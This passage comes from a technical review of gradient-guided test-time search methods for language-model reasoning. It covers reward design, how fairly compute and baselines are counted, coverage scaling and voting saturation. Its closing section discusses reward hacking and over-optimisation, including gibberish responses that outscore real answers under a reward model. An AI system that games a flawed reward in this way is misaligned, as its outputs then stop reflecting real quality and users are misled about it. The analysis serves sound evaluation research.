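The reward is meant to measure confidence. For each placeholder, the program averages the negative log-probabilities of the generator's k most probable next tokens. With k = 10, ten tokens at 10% each give a score of 2.3. One token at 99.1% and nine at 0.1% each give 6.2, so a more certain prediction scores higher. But extreme uncertainty also scores high. A generator that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would score 11.5.

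This reward is always positive, so every update moves the vectors in the direction of the noise just drawn, even if that noise lowered the reward. A higher reward only makes the step longer. The updates are also tiny under the default settings that Ye and colleagues report (η = 0.005, σ = 5). With a reward of 5, the first update moves the vectors by a thousandth of the noise just tested. Even at the twentieth step, after the noise has shrunk, the update is only about 5% of the noise. If the program keeps the noisy trial vectors themselves, LTPO works much like best-of-20 over random vectors, with confidence as the score.

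Ye and colleagues included a good control that uses the same prompt and placeholders but leaves the vectors unchanged. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ASDiv-Aug is a set of elementary word problems.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ASDiv-Aug | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 76.9 | 48.6 | 79.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Placeholders, not optimised | 80.7 | 46.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
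| LTPO, tuned for each benchmark | 81.3 | 49.0 | 89.7 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| LTPO, one fixed setting | 80.3 | 45.8 | 88.1 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

On GSM8K and ASDiv-Aug, most of the gain over chain of thought comes from the prompt and its placeholders. With one fixed setting, LTPO does slightly worse than the unoptimised placeholders on all three larger benchmarks. It leads by one problem on each AIME.

With tuning, LTPO beat the control on the three larger benchmarks for all four generators, but by only 1.2 points on average. It also succeeded on 14 more of the 240 AIME attempts. The AIME has no training set, so Ye and colleagues tuned on GSM8K and then made "minimal adjustments" for the AIME, which may favour LTPO on such small tests. When they allowed Qwen-3-14B up to 64,000 tokens per answer, LTPO solved 48 of 60 AIME problems and chain of thought solved 45.

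Increasing confidence can also move the search toward wrong answers. One question asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The correct answer, 2220, received a reward of 4.8, while a fluent solution ending in the wrong answer, 120, received 6.4. Ye and colleagues prove that a small step along the confidence gradient improves expected correctness only if that gradient and the gradient of expected correctness point in broadly the same direction. They also show that the search can settle at a maximum of confidence where the answers are nearly always wrong.

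A related method, *Soft Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), adds noise to the embedding of the first answer token and decodes greedily, so each noisy vector leads to exactly one answer. Unlike a single policy-gradient step, it uses every earlier trial to choose the next vector, by fitting a statistical model to all the vectors and scores so far. This is Bayesian optimisation, which works poorly above 20 or 30 dimensions, so the method searches a small random projection of the embedding.

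Its score is the log-probability of the whole text, plus 1 if the answer matches one that the generator produces after comparing several candidates. As Zhu and colleagues write the formula, the log-probability could easily outweigh the 1 for a match, since the log-probabilities of two long answers often differ by more than 1. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which uses LatentSeek and LTPO as baselines, describes another variant, SLOT, which optimises one vector per question and adds it to the generator's final hidden states.

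### GradCuit: a path from every later token

In LatentSeek, each hidden state gets a gradient only from its own token. If the mistake is in the last line, the update still lowers the probability of the opening words, whether or not they caused it. GradCuit gives each adjustable vector a gradient from the whole answer.

Yu and colleagues add a fixed sentence after the question: "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step." They run it through the first half of the network's layers and optimise the resulting hidden-state vectors. In the remaining layers, every later token can attend to these vectors, so changing a vector can change the probability of any later token, and backpropagation can run from each later token to each vector. The update uses the full sum over tokens from the score-function formula.

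The generator also checks its own answers here, but it gets only the question and the final answer as input. The reward is 0 if it accepts the answer and −1 if it doesn't. The program stops when the generator accepts an answer. Otherwise, it makes one Adam step and has the generator write a new greedy answer, for up to ten updates. If the generator accepts none of the answers, the program returns the last one.

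Because the search stops at a reward of 0, every update that GradCuit makes uses a reward of −1. The reward therefore determines only whether the search continues. The direction of each update comes from the generator's own derivatives and makes the rejected answer less probable.

GradCuit inserts no altered tokens, so it avoids the damage that LatentSeek does to the text. Yu and colleagues show both methods on a problem that asks for an odd number t below 23 such that t(t + 2) leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23. LatentSeek changed its answer from 19 to 20 and wrote "that that", while GradCuit changed its answer from 20 to 17, which is correct.

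GradCuit averaged 64.5% accuracy over five generators, three benchmarks and two answer formats, compared with 62.1% for a majority vote over five samples, 60.8% for LatentSeek and 57.9% for chain of thought. GradCuit was also less sensitive to step size than LatentSeek. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, GradCuit's accuracy stayed between 51.4% and 53.8% over seven step sizes, while LatentSeek's ranged from 47.6% to 51.8%.

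With the same small Llama model, inserting the vectors a quarter or half of the way through the network generally worked best, and inserting them three quarters of the way through could do harm. Yu and colleagues also found that connecting words such as "because" and "therefore" had the strongest gradients, meaning that their probabilities react most to the vectors. This isn't evidence that changing those words corrects the answer.

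### How much the direction contributes

GradCuit's ablation is a better test of the direction than LatentSeek's controls, because its random version has the same stopping rule and ten-update limit. The averages cover five generators on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. All answers were in boxed format.

| Version | Answers it can try | Stops when the generator accepts | Average accuracy |
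|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 | No | 60.5% |
| Fixed sentence inserted, no updates | 1 | No | 62.0% |
| Random updates | Up to 11 | Yes | 64.2% |
| Guided updates (full GradCuit) | Up to 11 | Yes | 66.6% |

The full method gains about six points over chain of thought: 1.5 from the inserted sentence, about 2.1 from trying more answers and checking them, and 2.4 from the guided direction. The guided direction helped more on MATH-500 (3.2 points) and GPQA-Diamond (3.0) than on GSM8K (1.1), where most first answers were already right.

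Each result comes from a single run, but guided updates beat random ones in 14 of the 15 combinations of generator and benchmark and tied in the other, so the difference is probably not due to chance. On the three generators used to compare the methods, GradCuit with random updates scored 60.6%, about the same as LatentSeek with guided updates at 60.3%. How a method inserts its vectors can therefore matter as much as whether its updates are guided.

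The 2.4 points may not be due to the direction of the updates alone, because the random updates were also much shorter. Yu and colleagues scaled each random update to a total length of 0.001, whereas Adam's first step changes every number by about 0.001. The inserted sentence has about 13 tokens, and in Llama-3.1-8B each has a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the first guided step is more than 200 times as long as a random update.

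A tiny move can change a greedy answer by switching which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the rest of the text may differ. Often, though, it will leave a wrong answer unchanged, and the generator will reject it again. Testing random moves of the same length as Adam's would show how much of the 2.4 points comes from the direction and how much from moving far enough to get a new answer.

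## Counting compute fairly

Yu and colleagues measure GradCuit's compute in rounds, where each round is one complete answer. They conclude that GradCuit's gains don't rely on extra rounds, because it averaged 2.42 rounds per question while majority voting and best-of-N each used five answers. But the round count leaves out the work GradCuit does before each new answer, when it runs the old answer through the generator again and backpropagates through half of the layers.

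### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Complete answers | Answer length, scoring, gradient steps |
| Tokens | Text that models read and write | Gradient steps, and the size of the model |
| Model calls | Forward passes, over one token or a whole sequence | The work in each pass, and whether passes can run side by side |
| Arithmetic | Multiplications and additions | Time spent moving data while the arithmetic units wait |
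| Wall-clock time | Seconds from start to finish | Nothing on one machine, but it changes with hardware, software and batch size |
| Memory | Peak gigabytes in use | How long the method occupies them |
| Money | The bill | Any method that the provider doesn't sell |

The most useful unit of compute depends on who is measuring it. For someone waiting for a single answer, it is the longest chain of calls that must run one after another. A company with thousands of users can keep its GPUs full, so arithmetic and memory limit how many answers it can produce. A customer of a paid interface pays per token and usually can't run a gradient step.

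### One answer and one gradient step

Suppose the generator has 7 billion weights, the reward model has 4 billion, and an answer is 1,000 tokens long. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The generator stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so writing an answer token by token takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass over the finished text. A backward pass takes about twice as much as a forward pass. Li and colleagues use the same ratio to estimate LatentSeek's compute.

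| Operation | Arithmetic (10¹³ operations) | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Write one answer | 1.4 | 1,000 |
| Score it | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gradient step, forward through both models | 2.2 | 1 or 2 |
| Gradient step, backward through both models | 4.4 | 0 |

The gradient step takes 6.6 × 10¹³ operations, as many as sampling and scoring three answers. Yet it counts as one or two model calls, while three sampled answers count as about 3,000. The factor of three is on the high side, because half of a normal backward pass computes gradients for the weights. A search never changes the weights, so a program can skip this part and use only about as many operations as two answers.

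Wall-clock time falls somewhere between these two counts, depending on batch size. For every call, the GPU has to read all 14 gigabytes of the generator's weights from memory, which takes about 3 milliseconds at 5 terabytes per second. The 1,000 calls needed to sample one answer therefore take about 3 seconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. The gradient step reads the weights only a few times and takes about 0.13 seconds at 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so it is about twenty times faster than sampling a single answer. But if the GPU generates 64 answers in parallel, each reading of the weights serves all 64. The average time per answer is then well under a tenth of a second, so the gradient step is slower.

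By the same arithmetic, GradCuit uses slightly more compute than the five-answer vote. It generates 2.42 answers on average, which means 1.42 updates. Each update needs a forward pass over the whole answer and a backward pass through half of the layers, which together take about as much arithmetic as generating two answers. The total is equivalent to generating about 5.3 answers, even before counting the generator's checks of its own answers. The vote needs no checks, and its five answers can be generated in parallel, whereas GradCuit has to generate its answers in sequence.

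LatentSeek's updates take much less compute because the gradient passes only through the last layer. However, Li and colleagues greatly underestimate the total compute. Their figures for a pass through Llama-3.1-8B match the compute for one of its 32 layers, and their figures for writing 512 tokens match the compute for one token. Correcting both errors raises the estimate for a pass about 65-fold.

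The paper uses the estimate to compare LatentSeek with Genius, a method that trains the model, and concludes that LatentSeek takes less arithmetic for up to about 194,000 questions. The 65-fold error cancels out because it affects both sides of the comparison. But the comparison leaves out the arithmetic for writing and checking LatentSeek's first answer. Including it lowers the break-even point to about 85,000 questions.

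### What the 40.2% saving measures

Wang and colleagues report that ∇-Reasoner needs up to 40.2% fewer model calls than the sampling baselines with instruction-tuned generators, and about 10% fewer with base models. They count a pass over one token and a pass over a whole sequence as one call each, because the two can take similar amounts of time on ideal parallel hardware. They also want a measure that doesn't depend on how well today's serving software handles gradients.

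∇-Reasoner does make fewer calls, because most of its rollouts start partway through an answer and the generator writes fewer tokens. But the metric barely counts the gradient steps. Best-of-8 with 1,000-token answers takes about 8,000 calls, and a 40.2% reduction leaves about 4,800. Fifty gradient steps would account for only about 100 of those calls but require as much arithmetic as sampling up to 150 answers.

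The metric also treats two kinds of parallel work differently. A gradient step processes 1,000 tokens at once and counts as one or two calls. Best-of-8 can write eight answers at once, but the metric counts every token of every answer. If calls are used to estimate time, best-of-8 should take about as long as 1,000 calls. ∇-Reasoner must score one rollout before deciding where to start the next, so its 4,800 calls happen mostly in sequence. For one user with one question, it would take nearly five times as long as best-of-8.

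The paper's appendix compares running times for 83 AMC problems on a server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs.

| | Best-of-8 | ∇-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | 136.1 s | 106.2 s |
| Gradient steps | none | 45.9 s |
| Total time | 136.1 s | 152.1 s |
| Arithmetic operations | 9.54 × 10¹⁵ | 2.46 × 10¹⁷ |

∇-Reasoner takes 12% longer than best-of-8 but uses 26 times as much arithmetic. The same arithmetic would be enough to sample about 200 answers per question instead of eight.

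These times are simulated. Wang and colleagues recorded each method's work, replayed it in large batches, and divided the total time for gradient steps by eight to spread it over the GPUs. A replay has all the rollouts in advance, but the real program has to wait for each score, so the real method would take longer unless the replay preserved those waits.

The baseline looks slow as well. Best-of-8 generated 664 answers of at most 1,024 tokens in 136 seconds, or at most 5,000 tokens per second, which is low for even one H200 running a model of this size. It performed 7 × 10¹³ operations per second, less than a tenth of Nvidia's rated speed for one H200, while the gradient steps used about two thirds of the rated speed of all eight. Wang and colleagues use this difference to explain why 26 times the arithmetic takes only slightly more time. It also means that best-of-N had a lot of spare capacity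 and, with fuller batches, could probably have generated many more answers in the same 152 seconds.

The ∇-Reasoner paper's plots of accuracy against compute also count model calls, and ∇-Reasoner is more accurate than best-of-N and voting at every budget tested. Plotting the same results against the number of arithmetic operations would compare ∇-Reasoner at eight rollouts with sampling at about 200 rollouts, a budget the experiments didn't include.

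### GGRO against the clock

Lin and Zhang timed GGRO and other methods on 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator. One benchmark consists of general requests, with answers of at most 150 tokens, and the other two test reasoning and allow up to 1,024. Two of the other methods, rejection sampling and CARDS, use less compute than best-of-64. Rejection sampling draws answers one at a time and tends to accept the first with a high enough reward. CARDS does the same for one segment of an answer at a time.

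| Method | General requests | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 201 min | 1,092 min | 1,293 min | 52.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 100 min | 340 min | 567 min | 53.2% |
| CARDS | 92 min | 286 min | 528 min | 50.3% |
| GGRO | 252 min | 274 min | 367 min | 54.0% |

GGRO is 3.5 times as fast as best-of-64 on MMLU-Pro and four times as fast on ARC-Challenge, but 26% slower on general requests, where answers are short. Sampling 64 short answers takes little compute, while GGRO must still compute gradients and rewrite segments. GGRO also intervenes more often on general requests, because Lin and Zhang set a lower entropy threshold for them than for reasoning.

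Best-of-64 was a weak baseline on the reasoning benchmarks. In Lin and Zhang's plot of accuracy against time on MMLU-Pro, for best-of-2 to best-of-48, accuracy peaks and then declines while the reward keeps rising. A smaller N would therefore have been both faster and more accurate. If running time is proportional to N, best-of-18 would take as long as GGRO on MMLU-Pro, and best-of-16 would take as long on ARC-Challenge.

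GGRO has a smaller speed advantage over the methods that use less compute. On MMLU-Pro, it takes 35% less time than rejection sampling and is 0.8 points more accurate, though that accuracy difference is within the variation between runs. On ARC-Challenge, it takes 4% less time than CARDS. But on general requests, rejection sampling and CARDS are both at least two and a half times as fast as GGRO.

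Batch size affects these comparisons too. Lin and Zhang ran everything on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, and the two 8-billion-weight models took up about 29 gigabytes. Best-of-64 could therefore write only 16 answers at a time in the safety test and 8 at a time on general requests. A larger GPU would speed up best-of-64 much more than GGRO, which works on one answer at a time.

The batch size also explains most of the difference in memory use. In the safety test, best-of-64 peaked at 44 gigabytes and GGRO at 32. Sampling the 64 answers one at a time would lower best-of-64's peak to about 29 gigabytes, which is what rejection sampling used. That would take longer, so memory figures are of little use without running times.

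The table doesn't give a running time for the version of GGRO without gradients, which was nearly as accurate on MMLU-Pro. That version should be faster because it skips the backward passes through the reward model. Timing it would show how much extra time the gradient takes for its small gain in accuracy, and what the program could achieve by using that time for more segments.

### Matching budgets

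Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, compared seven reasoning methods at equal budgets. They measured the budget in queries, in tokens and in money, with the bill given by

cost = a × (input tokens) + b × (output tokens),

where a and b are the provider's prices. They recommend tokens as the best single measure because the number of tokens reflects both the time and the bill. This works for methods that only prompt a model, which are the only kind they tested. A gradient step writes no tokens at all.

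Each method could use at most 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency sampled 20 answers. In multi-agent debate, six copies of the model answered, read one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds, using 18 queries in total. Reflexion, which has the model criticise its answer and try again, used 10 attempts and 9 criticisms. The tests covered mathematics, common-sense questions and questions that require combining several facts.

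Self-consistency beat both methods on four of the five datasets and matched them on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. Reflexion did worst on all five. Self-consistency also mostly beat three methods that change the prompt, for instance by asking for a plan first. The exception was HotpotQA, where a vote over answers that began with a plan did better than self-consistency's ordinary vote.

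Debate looks less efficient when compute is counted in tokens than in queries. Suppose a question has 100 tokens and an answer has 200. Sampling 18 independent answers then takes 5,400 tokens of reading and writing. If six copies of the model debate for three rounds and each reads all the earlier answers, they also make 18 queries but use 27,000 tokens, five times as many.

Debate also gains less accuracy from each query. Its first round is identical to sampling six answers, and the gains slow down once the copies of the model start reading each other's answers. Wang, Jain and colleagues found that the answers became less varied as the debate went on, so the copies probably converged on shared mistakes.

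Tree-of-thought's results on the Game of 24 were more mixed. With GPT-4, it beat every other method by a wide margin even at equal budgets, because the others stopped improving early. With GPT-3.5, it did considerably worse than self-consistency, even though Wang, Jain and colleagues gave it a better rating prompt than the standard one.

The experiments used models from 2023, and none of the methods used a trained reward model. Some later work on search has partly adopted the practice of comparing methods at equal compute. Misaki and colleagues compared adaptive branching with repeated sampling at equal numbers of calls. The DREAM experiments compared methods at similar numbers of tokens, but that count leaves out the compute used by DREAM's large reward model.

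### When the baseline moves

An unfair baseline can distort a comparison more than an unfair unit of compute. Li et al. and Yu et al. both tested chain of thought, voting and LatentSeek on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yu worked on both papers. The table shows accuracy in per cent for each answer format.

| Method | Li and colleagues, box | Li and colleagues, JSON | Yu and colleagues, box | Yu and colleagues, JSON |
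|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 50.2 | 69.1 | 81.7 | 76.6 |
| Majority vote (3 or 5 samples) | 55.3 | 74.3 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| LatentSeek | 78.5 | 83.7 | 82.6 | 78.2 |
| LatentSeek's gain over chain of thought | 28.3 | 14.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

With boxed answers, the gain shrinks from 28.3 points to 0.9, almost entirely because the baseline is higher. Both groups used the same instruction for boxed answers and decoded greedily, so neither the prompt wording nor the decoding method can explain the difference. Yu and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per answer and Li and colleagues 1,024, but few solutions to grade-school problems need more than 1,024. The most likely remaining cause is how each program applied the chat format or extracted the final answer. Li and colleagues added a reward for correct formatting when they ran LatentSeek with this generator and boxed answers, which suggests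 that formatting was a problem.

When testing LTPO, Ye and colleagues measured the same generator at 76.9% with chain of thought, much closer to Yu and colleagues' figure. Li and colleagues also quote other researchers' score of 83.4% for chain of thought with worked examples in the prompt, compared with 83.7% for LatentSeek. On MATH-500, however, chain of thought with worked examples scored 42.5% and LatentSeek scored 54.6%.

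Li and colleagues found that LatentSeek beat self-consistency on every average. In Yu and colleagues' tests, LatentSeek trailed self-consistency on four of the six averages over generators, by as much as 7.9 points on MATH-500 with JSON. These tests may have put LatentSeek at a disadvantage. Yu and colleagues used its published code, but with one step size for all models and benchmarks, whereas Li and colleagues had tuned the step size separately. Yu and colleagues also replaced LatentSeek's four-part reward with a single verdict on the final answer.

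Yu and colleagues' voting baseline has weaknesses too. It sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and compared answers as exact strings, so "1/2" and "0.5" counted as different answers. With Llama-3.1-8B and boxed answers on MATH-500, voting scored 46.4%, while a single greedy chain scored 50.6%. Their best-of-5 baseline gave every accepted answer the same reward and returned the last one, although returning the most common accepted answer would have taken no extra compute. GradCuit's average lead of 2.4 points over voting is small enough for choices like these to matter.

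### A protocol for comparing searches

A fair test of a gradient-guided search needs the following.

1. The methods get equal budgets in two units that favour different kinds of work, such as arithmetic and wall-clock time. The times come from the same hardware, with batches as large as each method allows, and the comparison covers several budgets.
2. The baselines get as much tuning as the new method, on separate questions. This includes the number of samples, the temperature and the program that extracts answers. A baseline far below published scores for the same model is a reason to look for a bug.
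3. Each method runs several times, on enough questions to detect the difference that the paper claims.
4. One version of the method leaves out the gradient and keeps everything else, including the number of attempts, the stopping rule and the size of the changes. This version also gets to spend the computation that the gradient steps would have used.

Comparing two methods reliably takes more questions than most of these papers use. If exactly one of the two methods is right on a tenth of n questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.1/n). With 500 questions, that is 1.4 points, so a lead smaller than about 2.8 points could plausibly be due to chance. Detecting a 2-point lead takes about 1,000 questions, and detecting a 1-point lead takes about 4,000.

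| Method | Cost units reported | Baselines | Runs | Version without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∇-Reasoner | Model calls; time and arithmetic on one benchmark | Eight samples; default settings for tree search | One on MATH-500, four on the smaller sets | None with accuracy results |
| GGRO | Time and memory | Tuned settings, but N fixed at 64 | Four on safety and reasoning | Yes, but not timed |
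| LatentSeek | Updates, tokens and arithmetic | Three samples, ten in one test | Single results | One noisy attempt, or updates that can't stop early |
| GradCuit | Rounds | Five samples, fixed settings | One | Yes, but with much shorter steps |

GGRO comes closest to following the protocol. Lin and Zhang could complete most of it with their existing experimental setup by timing the version without gradients and letting it try more segments until it runs as long as the full method.

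## Where the gains level off

Most searches improve accuracy quickly at first and then more slowly, and some eventually reduce it, so a comparison at a single budget can be misleading. Saturation is the point beyond which more search adds little or no accuracy. It depends on which answers the generator can produce, how well the method picks among them, how reliable the reward model is, and how much searching the generator already does within one answer.

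### Coverage rises more and more slowly

The best-known measurements of coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples, come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), which used up to 10,000 samples per problem. Bay and Yearick (2026) re-analysed the released samples in *When More Sampling Hurts*. On MATH problems, a single answer was right 27% of the time for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 48% of the time for the 70-billion-weight version, but both models reached 98% coverage at 10,000 samples.

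Some of that coverage probably comes from lucky guesses, because many MATH answers are small whole numbers. If 1% of the 10,000 samples ended in a random number from 0 to 99, those 100 guesses would include the right number 63% of the time, and a checker that compares only final answers would accept it.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage after k samples roughly follows

−log(coverage) ≈ a · k^(−b),

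where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. Once coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems that remain unsolved. That share therefore shrinks as a power of k. If b is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many samples, and if b is 0.3, it takes ten times as many.

This is puzzling because, if each sample solves a given problem with probability p, the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks much faster than a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked 128 MATH problems and found that the failure rate on each one shrinks at this faster rate. The average failure rate falls slowly because a few problems have a very small p and remain unsolved long after the generator has solved the rest.

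After k samples, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k, so what matters is how many problems have a p close to zero. If the density of problems near p = 0 is C · p^(b−1), then averaging (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−kp), over the problems gives

unsolved share ≈ ∫ C · p^(b−1) · e^(−kp) dp = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in coverage implies this kind of tail. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same relation.

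For example, suppose the density of problems is 1/(2√p), so the average p is 1/3 and b is 0.5. The generator then leaves 27% of problems unsolved after 10 samples, 9% after 100, 2.8% after 1,000 and 0.9% after 10,000. If every problem had p = 1/3, 10 samples would leave less than 2% unsolved.

To forecast coverage, Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the distribution of p across problems and use the relation to calculate b from it, instead of fitting a line to the coverage curve. On synthetic data, this reduced the relative error in b by about a factor of ten, so a user could judge whether a very large budget is worthwhile before using it.

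Even a flat coverage curve doesn't prove that the generator can't solve the remaining problems. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the failures at any finite budget include both problems the generator can never solve and problems it solves very rarely. If 10,000 samples contain no right answer, the chance that any one sample is right is probably below 0.0003, but it may not be zero.

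On the hardest problems, where p is small, doubling p has the same effect on coverage as doubling the number of samples. With b = 0.5, either change cuts the unsolved share by about 29%. A candidate that takes one gradient step through both models uses as much arithmetic as three or four plain ones, so the step has to multiply p by three or four to match plain sampling with the same arithmetic. It could do that on some problems. But as the three-token example showed, gradients on logits push improbable tokens only weakly, and the hard problems are the ones where a right answer is most likely to need such tokens.

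### Selection stops much sooner

Without an exact checker, a method has to choose one answer from its samples. As more samples are drawn, voting stops improving while coverage is still rising. Bay and Yearick measured the gap between voting accuracy and coverage on two sets of released samples.

| Generator and benchmark | Samples per problem | One answer | Vote | Coverage | Part of the gap recovered |
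|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% | 30% |

The last column shows the gain from voting divided by the gain that a perfect selector would achieve on the same samples. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* calls this oracle-gap recovery. A low figure means better selection would help more than extra samples.

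The accuracy of voting with the 1-billion-weight model leveled off at about 64 samples. On a typical problem, the model's 256 answers were as spread out as if they had been split equally among about thirteen different answers. The vote was right on 45% of the problems, but the model was right more than half the time on only 20%. So more than half of the vote's correct answers came from problems where the right answer was in the minority but won because the wrong answers were scattered.

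Some models benefit from more than the few dozen samples that Bay and Yearick conclude are enough for a vote. Komiyama and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B kept improving as the number of votes rose from 10 to 100 on all four of their benchmarks.

The accuracy of a single answer doesn't predict the gain from voting. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs benchmarks with the same single-answer accuracy, 75%, on which voting helps, hurts, makes no difference or reverses direction as the number of votes grows. If each question has one possible wrong answer and the generator is right 75% of the time on every question, the accuracy of voting approaches 100%. If the generator is instead right 95% of the time on three fifths of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest, the accuracy of voting approaches 60%.

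When questions are hard, voting can lower accuracy on more of them than it improves and still raise the average. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. Compared with a single sampled answer, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

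Average accuracy rises because voting can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. When a wrong answer is the most common, the right one has a probability below 50%, so voting can't lower accuracy by more than 50 points. The largest losses were 47 and 46 points. When the right answer is the most common of four options, its probability can be as low as about 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by up to about 75 points. The largest gains were 66 and 70 points.

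Agreement between samples didn't predict which questions voting would harm. In the group of questions with the most agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%, which is close to guessing. Bahuguna also tried a rule that stops after eight samples if at least six agree and otherwise draws 64. It matched the accuracy of 64 votes with about two thirds of the samples. These are small models, and Llama is barely above chance on this benchmark, so agreement may be more informative for stronger models, as it was for the much larger PaLM on grade-school mathematics.

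Selecting the right answer is hard when few samples contain it. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes a set of 16 samples for a 2026 AIME problem whose answer is 39. In that set, 0 appeared six times, 501 five times and 39 twice, so the vote returned 0. The paper's method compares unfinished solutions and copies those where the generator is more certain. With this method, 39 appeared ten times out of 16 and won. One example can't show how often this works, and the method will favour a wrong answer whenever the generator is confidently wrong.

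A better scorer can prevent many of the errors made in choosing among samples. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that voting over 32 samples chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time when the samples included both right and wrong answers. A trained verifier cut this to 3.1%. But a short program can check a Countdown solution exactly, so the result is weak evidence about questions where no such program exists. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) tests selection among four samples, and the advantage in its title depends on a stronger verifier. A user who has a stronger model for checking could often have it answer the question as well.

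Hidden-state search also plateaus. Li and colleagues plotted LatentSeek's accuracy on GSM8K against the number of updates. Accuracy kept rising when the answer key supplied the reward. When the generator's own scores supplied it, accuracy rose quickly, levelled off, and started to rise again after many more updates. Li and colleagues attribute the plateau to errors in those scores.

### When a higher reward means a worse answer

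With more samples, the accuracy of voting levels off, but the accuracy of best-of-N with an imperfect reward model can fall. Suppose 30% of a generator's answers are right, 69% are wrong and score below every right answer, and 1% are wrong but score above every right answer. Best-of-N succeeds if the N samples include a right answer and no overrated wrong answers, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

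| N | 1 | 4 | 10 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 73% | 88% | 53% | 8% |

The reward of the chosen answer never falls as the number of samples, N, grows. But accuracy peaks at ten samples, and by 256 the search almost always finds an answer that the reward model scores too highly.

Gao and colleagues described this pattern, called over-optimisation, in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As optimisation moved answers further from the generator's original output, their quality rose, peaked and then fell, while the score guiding the optimisation kept rising. Later work found the same pattern in test-time search. Lin and Zhang cite several such papers from 2025, including one by Khalaf and colleagues on reward hacking at inference time.

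In Lin and Zhang's own MMLU-Pro plots, best-of-N shows this pattern but GGRO doesn't. As refinement steps per segment increase from one to eight, GGRO's accuracy keeps rising, while its reward rises moderately and then settles. Lin and Zhang conclude that GGRO is less prone to reward hacking than best-of-N because it compares only a few candidates at a time, so it rarely encounters the extreme scores where the reward model's errors dominate.

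That conclusion goes further than the data, because GGRO's curve stops at eight steps and best-of-N also improves at first. Extending the curve to 32 or 64 steps would test the claim properly. Lin and Zhang also didn't plot GGRO without gradients, so any resistance may come from working on short segments instead of from the gradient.

Counting candidates also understates how hard GGRO optimises. Best-of-N can make a particular answer at most N times as likely. Choosing among eight sampled versions of each segment can make a three-segment answer up to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 times as likely, and each further segment multiplies the limit by eight. There is no such limit when the gradient inserts a token that the generator would almost never write. GGRO's moderate rewards suggest that it stays well short of these extremes in practice, at least over eight steps.

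In principle, gradients should make over-optimisation worse, because they point to whatever raises the score fastest, including text that the generator would never write. In one test, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used an 8-billion-weight model from Skywork-Reward-V2, the family that supplied reward models for both GGRO and ∇-Reasoner. Every gibberish response scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, by 26 points on average.

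The log-probability term in ∇-Reasoner's loss strongly discourages gibberish. Suppose that each token in a 200-token gibberish answer is about 150 times less probable than a token of fluent text. The answer's log-probability is then about 1,000 lower than that of a fluent answer of the same length, and a reward 26 points higher outweighs this difference only if λ, the weight on the reward, is above 38. GGRO has no such penalty, but its text also stays mostly fluent because the generator writes everything after each inserted token.

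Neither safeguard helps when the generator readily writes a wrong solution that the reward model overrates, because the solution's log-probability barely lowers its score. Most errors in mathematical reasoning are of this kind, and best-of-N is equally vulnerable to them.

In the experiments so far, gradients probably did little extra harm because they changed little. ∇-Reasoner moves each logit by about a tenth of a point, and GGRO takes at most eight steps per segment. These small changes also limit what the gradient can contribute. Following the gradient further could reach better answers that the generator seldom writes, but would also reach more of the reward model's errors. ∇-Reasoner and GGRO would then depend more on their final comparison of rewards, which uses the same reward model that the search has just exploited.

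### Generators that already search

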